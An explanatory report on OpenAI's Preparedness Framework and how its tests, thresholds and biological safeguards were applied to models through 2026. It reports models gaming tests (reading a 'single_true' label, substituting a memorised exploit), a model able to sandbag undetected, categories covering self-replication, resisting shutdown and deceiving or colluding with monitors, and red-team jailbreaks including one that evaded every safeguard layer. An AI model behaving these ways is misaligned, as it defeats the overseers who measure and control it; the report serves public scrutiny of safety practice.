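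Automated tests can also have flaws that don't show in the scores. OpenAI retired an older test in which a model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. When staff read the transcripts, they found that some intermediate versions of the model had worked out that only one would bind, because a label in the test's software contained "single_true".

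#### Deep Dives

OpenAI uses the name "Deep Dives" for its slower tests, such as red-teaming and laboratory studies. These tests check whether the automated results show what they appear to show. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can also ask for any other evidence it wants.

Cybersecurity shows why this is useful. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated test of whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. But OpenAI suspected that Astra remembered some of the flaws from its training. In one case, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one, and exploited that instead. OpenAI then used a version of the test with newer flaws, and had its own experts watch the model attack real products without suggesting ideas to it. The attacks on real products were much closer to the definition of Critical, which involves exploiting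 unknown flaws without human guidance.

#### What the SAG can conclude

OpenAI compiles the results of the automated tests in the Capabilities Report, with any observations that affect how to read them. After reviewing the report, the SAG can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend the corresponding safeguards, or find that it has not and recommend no further action. If the evidence is not good enough for either finding, the SAG can ask for a Deep Dive.

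The framework lets the SAG clear a model when its automated scores are below the indicative thresholds, and a mistake here would do the most harm. The tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, but ruling out a capability requires an upper bound. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* therefore suggests a safety buffer to allow for how much more the model might do with better methods. For example, if OpenAI thought better tools could add ten points to a score, it would treat a model within ten points of the threshold as over it.

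The framework contains no such figure and says only that OpenAI takes the uncertainty into account. Precautionary designations partly serve the same purpose, but they depend on the SAG's judgment in each case. An agreed margin would be harder to dismiss shortly before a launch.

### Did Low and Medium matter?

OpenAI said it dropped the two lower levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. In 2023, it had argued that tracking gradations of risk would help it "get in front of escalating threats" and fit its protections to them more closely.

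The 2023 rules mostly support OpenAI's later view. They required nothing at Medium beyond what they required at Low. They allowed OpenAI to deploy only models rated "Medium or below", which means the same as "below High". OpenAI needed a definition of Medium only to decide whether safeguards had done enough for a High model, and no model it rated under the old scorecard reached that stage.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the framework allows, encourages, requests or demands. They concluded that removing the lower levels encourages OpenAI to deploy models with Medium capabilities without further safeguards. Their example is o1, which OpenAI rated Medium for weapons and persuasion and released in December 2024. But the old framework was still in force then and already permitted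 the release, so the revision did not change OpenAI's freedom to release such a model.

Removing the lower levels took away information. Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that one could call those levels non-functional, but regretted losing a scale that helped people compare models. In biology, the scale did give early warning. OpenAI first released a model rated Medium for weapons in September 2024, nine months before it announced, in June 2025, that its models were approaching High.

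The June announcement also shows that OpenAI can give a warning without a Medium level. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had explained at the time how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding its tests and adding security controls. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI is to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding, so it still has a reason to plan ahead.

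For the public, test scores can be more informative than a Medium rating if OpenAI publishes the indicative thresholds beside them, as it did for Astra in biology. A reader can see that a score of 0.53 is close to a threshold of 0.60 and that 0.45 is far from 0.75, whereas the old scorecard might have given both the same rating. But scores are harder to follow than the old ratings, which were crude but let anyone see when a model had moved up from Low to Medium. OpenAI also replaces its tests often enough that a series of scores may end after a few models.

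## Why did persuasion leave the framework and AI self-improvement enter it?

The April 2025 revision also changed which dangers OpenAI measures. OpenAI dropped persuasion, moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of subjects for further research, and made AI self-improvement a Tracked Category. It justified these choices with five new criteria, which it drew partly from a similar framework by Meta. To be tracked, a capability must create a risk that is:

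1. plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a chain of causes leading from frontier AI to a severe harm;
2. measurable, meaning that tests exist, or could be built, that closely track the potential for that harm;
3. severe, meaning that it could reach the framework's bar for severe harm;
4. net new, meaning that the same people could not already do this, at the same scale and cost, with older tools such as those of 2021;
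5. instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once or that nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

A risk that fails any of these criteria is excluded. OpenAI briefly explained each change but did not go through the criteria one by one, so it is not always clear which one led to the change.

### Persuasion

Persuasion meets the first and fourth criteria fairly easily. On the first, a government could use a persuasive model to incite mass violence, for example. On the fourth, propaganda is old, but until recently nobody could cheaply hold a tailored conversation with each of a million people.

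It is less clear whether persuasion can be measured. OpenAI had tested for it since 2024, but with single articles, short exchanges and games, which are very different from a sustained campaign. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote several critics of the change, but also an unnamed safety researcher from outside OpenAI who thought it reasonable. He said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than weapons or hacking.

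OpenAI explained the removal in terms of severity, writing that the framework covers risks that meet its definition of severe harm and that persuasion does not fit the criteria. Under that definition, a rigged election is not a severe harm unless it also leads to mass casualties or enormous economic damage. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought instead that the only technical ground for leaving persuasion out was the fifth criterion, which requires the harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. Propaganda usually works slowly and other people can answer it, so the harm is neither instantaneous nor irremediable.

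Either reason is defensible for the models of 2025, but not for the Critical level of the 2023 framework, at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. Such a model could get thousands of people killed. Mowshowitz adds that the harm might also be irremediable, because the model would dissuade the people who could stop it.

The five criteria also don't explain why OpenAI left persuasion off the research list. That list is for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm, and persuasion seems to fit that description. OpenAI could have kept studying it under the framework without setting a threshold.

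#### Rules and monitoring instead of tests

OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways. It bans using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work on technical standards and state laws for showing where content came from.

One advantage of this approach is that investigators can see a real campaign, including its fake accounts and targets, which no test before release can show them. A capability threshold also would not distinguish good uses of persuasion from bad ones. Goldman and Kahn, for example, mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories.

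The critics in their article made different complaints. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings and other institutions, said OpenAI was ignoring context, because persuasion could be extremely dangerous to children or people living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake when language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving risks lower priority just as their models came close to posing them.

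Radsch's examples mostly describe harms that the framework excludes on purpose, so they are better arguments against the high bar itself than against applying it to persuasion. Bogen's point is harder to answer, because persuasion was the one category in which every model from GPT-4o to o3-mini had scored Medium. OpenAI's alternative also has a gap. Usage rules apply to customers, so they don't address a model that manipulates people without being asked to, and monitoring generally finds a campaign only after it has begun.

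Harmful manipulation has since come back in the Frontier Governance Framework, but it is still not a Tracked Category.

### Nuclear and radiological threats

Nuclear weapons were moved mainly because the risk is hard to measure and, to a lesser extent, because its plausibility is in doubt. The harm from a nuclear explosion would still be severe and instantaneous, and a bomb in the hands of a terrorist group would be new.

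OpenAI explained that basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but the expertise needed to make a working bomb is classified. It therefore cannot study the whole process outside a classified setting. It had already faced this limit when it tested o1 for nuclear and radiological risk without classified information. Building a bomb also requires fissile material and specialized equipment, which a chatbot cannot supply.

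This was the least controversial of the changes. Mowshowitz, who objected to most of the others, said he could accept it because biology was by far the greatest of these threats. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building such weapons, and it kept the subject as a Research Category.

### How OpenAI split up model autonomy

The 2023 framework's model autonomy category combined several abilities. OpenAI turned one of them, doing AI research, into the Tracked Category of AI self-improvement. Two others, acting alone over long periods and surviving as a self-copying program, became Research Categories because OpenAI thought their threat models were not yet mature enough for Tracked Categories.

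OpenAI called self-improvement a plausible, net new and potentially irremediable risk. The concern is that AI could speed up AI research so much that new dangers would appear faster than OpenAI could find and control them, until people could no longer control the AI. Severity is the weakest part of this case, because faster research does not kill anyone directly and OpenAI described the consequences as hard to predict. Persuasion also leads to mass harm only indirectly, but OpenAI made less allowance for that. The fifth criterion gives the best reason for treating the two differently, since a society can argue back against propaganda but may have no time to respond to a sudden jump in what AI can do.

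The Research Categories have no High or Critical thresholds. OpenAI lists a "potential response" for each:

| Research Category | What the model could do | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction | If the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, require a report on safeguards against misalignment (harmful action that nobody asked for) |
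| Sandbagging | Behave differently in safety or capability tests than in real use, so that the results mislead | Find a way of testing that overcomes this, or assume a cautious upper bound |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gain resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm | Make this a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive its overseers, collude with the models that monitor it or sabotage protections | If the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, show that the safeguards hold up anyway |
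| Nuclear and radiological | Help create a radiological threat, or help develop or obtain a nuclear one undetected | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

Oddly, a model meets the framework's description of replication only when its crimes would already amount to severe harm, so OpenAI would begin tracking the danger only after it existed. Mowshowitz thought autonomy was advancing so quickly that OpenAI should track it immediately, and cited a new benchmark, RepliBench, as evidence that models were close to being able to replicate. The cybersecurity category would cover some of these models, since a model that could break out of OpenAI's systems might well be rated Critical there. Mowshowitz also regretted the loss of "unknown unknowns", because OpenAI now has to identify a danger before the framework can cover it.

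OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could sandbag, or deliberately do badly in a test, without its monitors noticing. The framework describes sandbagging as requiring both the ability and a tendency to use it, and OpenAI's evidence was mostly of the ability. Overall, OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security rules.

### The thresholds for self-improvement

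A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI as much as giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This threshold concerns the model's effect on OpenAI rather than its performance on a task. Mowshowitz points out that a model could provide the same overall help without being able to do the assistant's job. He would have expected OpenAI to state the threshold as a percentage speedup, and guessed that giving each researcher one strong assistant would produce a speedup of 50% to 100%.

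He also asked why the comparison starts in 2024, while the one for biology starts in 2021. By his estimate, models in April 2025 were already very close to High if compared with the tools of 2021.

Reaching the High threshold in AI self-improvement brings fewer obligations than reaching it in the other two categories. The framework requires OpenAI to secure the model against theft, but High capability in self-improvement alone does not trigger a requirement for safeguards against misuse or misalignment.

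Critical means that AI research is fully automated, and OpenAI gives two signs of it. The early sign is an agent that is better than human research scientists. The late sign is that generational improvements, such as the one from o1 to o3, take a fifth of the time they took in 2024, and that this pace continues for several months.

OpenAI's example of the faster pace is four weeks per generation, which implies that a generation took 20 weeks in 2024. If "several months" means three, or about 13 weeks, OpenAI would have built three new generations before it could confirm that the threshold had been crossed. Those would have taken 60 weeks at the 2024 pace. Mowshowitz makes the same calculation but thinks the number would be at least four, since each new model would help to build the next.

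The late sign also has a high cutoff. If progress were four times as fast as in 2024, OpenAI would produce a new generation every five weeks, or about ten a year, but the late sign would never appear. The framework also applies its rules for Critical models to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach that level, which reduces the danger of finding out too late. But a great deal then depends on the forecast and the early sign, and the framework does not specify how to recognize a superhuman research scientist.

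In 2023, the Critical level included a model that could do AI research by itself, for example by finding and confirming a way to train models with half the computing power. A model could do this without being superhuman, so the revision loosened the threshold.

### Which models reached High

OpenAI released no model rated High for self-improvement until November 2026. GPT-5 and its successors up to GPT-6 Astra all stayed below the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, states that all three models in that family, Sol, Terra and Luna, were below it.

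By then, OpenAI was having trouble with its tests. Models were close to the maximum score on one of the older ones, and another turned out to contain problems that nobody could have solved under the test conditions. OpenAI introduced a new set of five with GPT-5.6 and used them again for Astra in September:

- In the debugging test, the model looks for 41 real faults in OpenAI's own research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, equivalent to 32 of the 41. This was better than GPT-5.6 Sol but below the indicative threshold for High.
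- KernelGen 1P tests whether a model can write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware. OpenAI said that Astra performed strongly.
- NanoGPT gives the model one graphics processor (GPU) and asks it to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible. The score is the share of the original training time that it saves, and the best human solution saves 72%. Astra did better than Sol.
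- PostTrainBench Lite gives the model five hours and one GPU to improve a small open-source model. It gets full marks for matching the version that the small model's developers had trained to follow instructions, and none if it cheats by training on the test questions.
- MLE-Bench Revised consists of 72 machine learning competitions, in which the model may check its result up to three times.

These tasks are realistic but small. OpenAI noted that success on NanoGPT does not show that a model could design and run the training of a frontier system. It is also unclear how a debugging score relates to the definition of High. A model that fixed all 41 faults might save the company a lot of time or only a little, depending on how much time its researchers spend debugging.

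On 17 November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in AI self-improvement and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below High. The system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), calls Astra the first model OpenAI was deploying externally to meet the threshold. That wording leaves open whether an internal model had met it earlier. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for admitting the result "rather than dodging". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on tests for Critical in biology and cybersecurity, but its self-improvement section lists only tests for High and some additional assessments.

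### Do the ratings fit what OpenAI says about its own research?

Three days after rating GPT-6 Astra below High, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The post reports that researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, and that many people at OpenAI had the impression that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

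*OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports that in mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research department worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a human. Until June, they had worked less than the humans did. It also reports that the median researcher used about $600 of AI output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said that other models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, which was a first for the company's models.

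The September rating is barely compatible with all this. An intern does less than a mid-career engineer, and not all of an agent's running time is useful work. Still, if a day of an agent's work had been worth a third of an engineer's, 3.1 such days would have come to about one extra engineer per researcher, which is roughly the definition of High. OpenAI must have thought that the agents' work was worth less than that, or that their help was too unevenly spread to count as an assistant for everyone. The gap between the median researcher and the heaviest users somewhat supports the second explanation.

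OpenAI also warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with these measures, because research has many bottlenecks, and that people still chose the priorities and judged the results. The newsletter Latent Space, which had early access to GPT-6 Astra, called it one of a new class of fully capable AI engineers, but this does not settle the question either, because its testers had tried the model on practical tasks and not on frontier research.

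High is defined by a model's effect on OpenAI's researchers, so data on how they work is more direct evidence than a score on 41 old bugs. The day after releasing GPT-6.2, OpenAI published a second post of such data, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on how much agents were speeding up research and where their performance was still uneven.

OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says this system would work under human supervision, and that it has not decided to pursue rapid self-improvement. But a successful automated researcher would be close to the framework's description of Critical capability. If the system reached that level, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

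## When are safeguards good enough, and how was that judged for the first High models?

A High rating in biology or cybersecurity requires OpenAI to protect a model against misuse before releasing it. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but this standard doesn't specify how good they must be. OpenAI first applied it to ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and to GPT-5 in August. It treated both models as High in biology without being sure that either was.

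### What goes into a Safeguards Report

OpenAI begins by working out the plausible ways in which a particular release could lead to severe harm. For each of them it chooses safeguards, decides how to measure whether they work, and sets a level of effectiveness that they have to reach. The Safeguards Report should then contain:

- the ways in which severe harm could happen, each matched with the safeguards and security controls against it;
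- details of how well those safeguards work;
- an assessment of the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place;
- any notable limitations of this information.

The SAG reads this alongside the Capabilities Report and the threat model, and considers comparable models that other developers have released. It can recommend release if it is confident the safeguards are sufficient. Otherwise it can ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

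OpenAI has to show that every plausible known way for malicious users to cause severe harm is covered by at least one of three claims. The robustness claim is that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, for instance because it refuses and withstands jailbreaks. OpenAI could support this by measuring how much effort skilled attackers need to succeed. The usage monitoring claim is that if the model does help, software and human reviewers will stop the user before the harm reaches "an unacceptable scale". The evidence could be the share of dangerous conversations that the monitors detect and how quickly staff act on them. The trust-based access claim is that people with access to the model will not use it for severe harm. OpenAI could support this with identity checks and a gradual release to wider groups.

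Which claim is convincing depends on the danger. Monitoring can work when an attacker needs the model's help for months, because OpenAI has time to notice. It is much less useful if the attacker needs only one answer. Trust-based access is hard to apply to a product that anyone can sign up for.

For a model that might cause severe harm by itself, the parallel claims are that it cannot act autonomously, has good values, or follows instructions ruling out the harm, that people and other AI systems oversee it reliably, or that the system around it gives it no means of causing the harm.

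### How sure must OpenAI be?

Zach Stein-Perlman objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the standard does not specify how sure OpenAI must be. The same objection applies to the individual safeguards. OpenAI sets a required level of effectiveness for each one, but the framework does not state those levels or a maximum for the residual risk.

The gap matters because the harms are so large. If an attack would kill 5,000 people, a one-in-a-hundred chance of it each year means 50 expected deaths a year, while a one-in-a-million chance means one expected death every 200 years. The SAG could call either risk sufficiently minimized without contradicting the framework.

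Stein-Perlman also questions some of the evidence OpenAI proposes to use, such as how often people jailbroke its earlier models. That rate is relevant to a danger that would take a hundred separate teams of attackers, because a few successes would be tolerable. It is weak evidence, though, of whether one sophisticated team could repeatedly jailbreak a new model, and in biology one team might be enough. Still, Stein-Perlman thinks misuse is a relatively low-stakes problem for models that OpenAI runs on its own computers, because small-scale misuse will probably come first and OpenAI can then withdraw the model.

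OpenAI does not directly defend the lack of a number, but it gives reasons for relying on judgment. It presents its safeguards as examples rather than a checklist because many of the techniques need further research. It also points out that experience is a limited guide, since safeguards may have to prevent harms that have never happened. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), it conceded that its assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon.

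These are good reasons not to publish a precise probability of catastrophe, which would be largely a guess, but weaker reasons not to set limits on things OpenAI can measure. For its first High models, OpenAI measured how many hours an expert needed to find a jailbreak and what share of dangerous answers a monitor caught. It could have announced beforehand which results would stop a release.

### The warning of June 2025

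OpenAI published that post on 18 June 2025 to announce that it expected its upcoming models to reach High in biology. Its best model at the time, o3, was below the threshold, but OpenAI had already put early versions of the planned safeguards on it. This let the company improve its software and fix problems in its human review before it had to depend on either. The board's Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the approach.

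OpenAI's main argument for acting early was that it did not think it acceptable "to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs". This comes close to rejecting Stein-Perlman's view that small misuse would give enough warning. OpenAI also promised not to release a High model until it was confident it had sufficiently mitigated the risks, and said this could mean delaying a release or turning off features.

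The post did not define "sufficiently", but an OpenAI representative gave a rough idea in an interview. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), he said the company needed "near perfection" and that human reviewers must quickly catch whatever the automated systems miss.

### Why OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent High

ChatGPT Agent came out a month later. It could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, the threshold for High. It still treated the agent as High in biology, which it had not done for any earlier model.

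The results of the written tests did not require this decision. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, a version of the agent without safety training did better than any earlier OpenAI model but scored below the median of 42% for scientists with PhDs. On questions about obscure practical knowledge, it beat the 80th-percentile scientist's score of 63%, as did every other model compared, but it did not reach 80%, the score for the experts' most common answers. On 350 virology questions, it did no better than its predecessors, all of which, even GPT-4o, had beaten the average human score of 40%.

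SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found clearer signs of progress. It gave the agent ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. On tasks where searching did not help much, the agent did about as well as o3. SecureBio thought the agent's ability to find and combine many sources would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

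OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the unrestricted agent. They rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10, and thought it could shorten days of research to minutes. They expected it to most benefit graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields, who already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate would still need practical skills, and the agent made mistakes that could set back a semi-experienced person by months. But the experts worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

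OpenAI based its decision on how these improvements added up. Earlier models had been "on the cusp" of High, and each new one was only slightly better. If OpenAI had raised the rating only when a model was clearly more dangerous than the last, its models could have crossed the threshold through a series of small improvements without the rating changing.

This is a sensible way to handle gradual progress, and one of the two possible mistakes is also much worse than the other. If OpenAI wrongly rates a model High, it does extra work and blocks some legitimate biologists, but if it wrongly rates one below High, it may give a terrorist the help they lacked. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who could not say for sure that the agent was dangerous, but thought that releasing it without comprehensive mitigations would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from NTI, an organization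 that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the rating as the kind of precaution that new technologies require.

The 2025 framework does not mention precautionary ratings, although its list of what the SAG may conclude is not exhaustive. It therefore has no rule for how likely a dangerous capability must be before OpenAI acts as if the model had it. OpenAI's wording has also varied. In August 2026 it said that it "cannot rule out" a Critical level for Astra's hacking abilities, whereas in biology it has said that it lacks definitive evidence of a High level. It is harder to tell from the biology wording what OpenAI believed, because a company can lack definitive evidence both of things it thinks very likely and of things it thinks fairly unlikely.

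### GPT-5 and organizational readiness

Three weeks later OpenAI gave the same rating to gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, and this time the case was weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the model as still "on the cusp" of High, and gives the main reason for the rating as "organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable. SecureBio's results show how little had changed since o3:

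| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Work with dangerous human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |

The models' lead over the experts is impressive because each expert answered questions chosen to suit their own field. But o3, which OpenAI had released in April with a rating below High, had the same lead. On OpenAI's new test, in which models had to find errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, gpt-5-thinking scored one percentage point higher than o3.

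OpenAI therefore gave different ratings to two models that were about equally capable in biology. By August it had the safeguards ready, so the higher rating added little burden. The readiness argument is reasonable, since a company that is used to running strict safeguards is more likely to be prepared for the next model. But because the two models had similar capabilities, the change from below High to High in 2025 is poor evidence of a jump in what the models could do. It also doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a model were close to the High threshold and the safeguards were not ready.

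### How the biological safeguards work

OpenAI's threat model had two routes to harm. In one, a novice uses the model to obtain or make a known biological threat, which matches the definition of High. In the other, an expert uses it to make, modify or use a known threat. The framework did not require OpenAI to address the second route at High, but outside specialists raised it and OpenAI covered it. OpenAI's whole case for the safeguards depends on its expectation that an attacker on either route would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months.

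It then sorted biological content into three groups. The first is help with weapons that has hardly any legitimate use, which the model should always refuse. The second is detailed help with making, altering or spreading agents that can reproduce, which could serve a vaccine laboratory as well as an attacker. The model may discuss these subjects in general terms but should not give the public usable instructions. The third is general scientific explanation, which the model can provide freely.

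Safety training teaches the model to keep to these limits. A fast classifier, a program that sorts text by topic, checks every conversation for biology. It passes anything relevant to a slower model, which reasons about the content and decides whether the user may see it. These filters examine the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and its final answers. Software and human reviewers also look for suspicious accounts. OpenAI can ban their owners and, in extreme cases, tell the police.

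GPT-5 added a complication because OpenAI also offered it through its API, which lets other companies build the model into their products. OpenAI may know who the developer is but not who is typing. It introduced an identifier that developers can attach to each of their users, and it may cut off a developer who declines to use the identifier after repeated harmful requests. OpenAI was also preparing a program to give vetted life science researchers a less restricted version, which would still block help with weapons.

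#### What the filters caught

OpenAI published each filter's recall, the share of relevant content it catches, and its precision, the share of the content it flags that is relevant.

| Filter | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor, on difficult examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI did state a requirement for the topic classifier, at least 95% recall, and the classifier met it. It stated no minimum for the reasoning monitor, which missed about one in six dangerous examples in its test. OpenAI made that test hard on purpose, partly by using jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor, so the miss rate in ordinary use should be lower. In exchange for high recall, the monitor also flagged acceptable content, which made up about a third of what it flagged in this test.

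By itself, 84% is far from near perfection, but an attacker also has to get past the model's training. ChatGPT Agent responded safely to 87.9% of the difficult prompts written by experts trying to break it. If the two filters then failed independently at their published rates, about 2.4% of those prompts would produce a harmful answer that reached the user. The filters would block about four harmful answers for each one that got through, and every block gives OpenAI a reason to look at the account.

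This estimate is rough, because the figures come from different sets of prompts and real failures are not independent, but it shows why OpenAI could accept imperfect layers. An attacker who needs hundreds of answers is likely to be noticed long before getting them all. However, a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many dangerous requests, could make every layer fail together, so OpenAI concentrated its testing on such jailbreaks.

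For GPT-5, OpenAI reused the filters without testing them again. The framework allows this, and gpt-5-thinking's own training had improved, with the model handling 92.1% of the experts' prompts safely. But OpenAI had trained it to give safe partial answers where older models would refuse, and these answers might be harder for a monitor to classify.

#### What the attackers found

OpenAI's staff and several outside organizations tried to break the safeguards before release. The outside groups included the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the research organization FAR.AI, and Gray Swan, a security company that runs an online platform for such tests.

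| Model | Testers | What they found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 16 people with biosafety-related PhDs | 16 of 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds | OpenAI fixed the problem or judged the content acceptable |
| ChatGPT Agent | UK AISI, in four rounds | 7 universal attacks | OpenAI fixed all 7 |
| ChatGPT Agent | FAR.AI, 40 hours | 3 weaknesses that defeated some layers but not all | No specific fix reported |
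| GPT-5 | 19 people with biology PhDs, about 380 hours | 46 possible jailbreaks, 3 of them practically useful for a weapon | The monitor would have blocked those 3 |
| GPT-5 | Gray Swan's participants, 28,367 attempts | 277 jailbreak reports, of which OpenAI reviewed 60 | The monitor would have blocked 58; the other 2 were grading errors |
| GPT-5 | FAR.AI, 80 hours | Partial weaknesses, and a possible full bypass that made the answers much worse | OpenAI was working on some of them and planned further work after release |
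| GPT-5 | UK AISI | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which evaded every layer | OpenAI was still fixing that one |

The outside testing improved the safeguards, particularly UK AISI's. OpenAI gave UK AISI information that ordinary attackers lack, including its monitors' reasoning. FAR.AI found ChatGPT Agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested similarly, but it warned that the system relied heavily on one kind of monitoring, which could become a single point of failure.

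The last row is the most informative about the standard. When OpenAI published the GPT-5 card, it knew of a jailbreak that got past all its safeguards and had not finished fixing it. It still judged the risk sufficiently minimized, arguing that anyone developing that jailbreak would have set off many warnings and lost their account. This is a fair argument about the person who develops a jailbreak, but it applies less to people who copy a finished one. To stop them, OpenAI depends on finding and fixing published jailbreaks quickly. It had set up a team for this and a program that pays outside researchers to report universal jailbreaks.

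#### The test with novices

OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT Agent, with its safeguards on, would help people like those in its main threat model. It recruited contractors with scientific or technical training in fields other than biology and gave them one-hour quizzes about two known biological threats. They could use a search engine for both quizzes and the agent for only one. On one threat, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the other, it was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it.

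OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect in this setting. The statistics support that conclusion but do not rule out a moderate effect. The bigger problem is that the quizzes lasted an hour, while OpenAI's threat model concerns someone who persists for weeks or months. The test therefore cannot show that users could not piece together dangerous information gradually over many sessions, although OpenAI cited it as evidence of that.

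### The final case for release

OpenAI acknowledged that someone might find a new universal jailbreak after release. It considered this risk sufficiently minimized, mainly because such jailbreaks are hard to discover, people who ask for dangerous biology may be banned, and the company expected to learn of public jailbreaks and respond to them. It judged several smaller risks in the same way, calling them "low", "limited" or "minimal". It did not publish an estimate of how many attackers might succeed, or how often.

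Outsiders can therefore see much of the evidence but not the standard it had to meet. The internal Safeguards Reports may be more precise, since what OpenAI published leaves out details that could help attackers. But it isn't obvious that publishing a maximum acceptable failure rate would help them.

Outsiders can check even less about the security of the weights, to which OpenAI devoted about a paragraph in each card. The post *ChatGPT Agent* criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it had met its own High standard for security, and for making the standard so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it. It also noted that OpenAI said nothing about safeguards against misalignment. The framework does not clearly require such safeguards for a model that is High only in biology, although the agent was built to act on its own.

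### Biology ratings since GPT-5

OpenAI has continued to rate its flagship models High in biology. In July 2026, it gave this rating to GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, including the two smaller models.

By then the written tests left much less doubt about what the models knew. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that Sol scored higher than any human expert on all four of its knowledge tests. SecureBio also tested the safeguards, after OpenAI had released Sol to a limited group of trusted organizations, by giving it a mixture of harmless and high-risk biological prompts. Sol answered 99% of the harmless ones properly but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%.

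OpenAI trains its models to give safe, general answers in some cases where other companies' models refuse, so this does not mean that a third of Sol's answers would have helped an attacker. But it is a poor result for a company that had claimed to err on the side of refusing too much. It also shows why it is useful for the same outsider to test several companies' models, since OpenAI's own figures only compare its models with each other.

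OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra High but not Critical in biology. It reports that Astra got 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen. GPT-5 had scored 41.4% a year earlier, though Astra's score leaves out questions it refused. Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on SecureBio's test of rare specialist knowledge. OpenAI also trained Astra to become more cautious with users its systems have flagged as potentially high risk.

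OpenAI still calls Astra's High rating precautionary, fourteen months after it first described a High rating that way, for ChatGPT Agent. If further laboratory studies showed that novices gain little from the model, OpenAI could lower the rating, and the framework would then no longer require these safeguards.

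## May OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model?

Yes, on certain conditions. Section 4.3 of the 2025 framework, titled "Marginal risk", concerns a case in which another company develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability, without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. OpenAI reasons that this could raise the risk of severe harm in the world and limit how much its own safeguards can reduce it. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires, but only if:

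1. it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
2. it publicly acknowledges the change;
3. it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and shares information to validate this claim.

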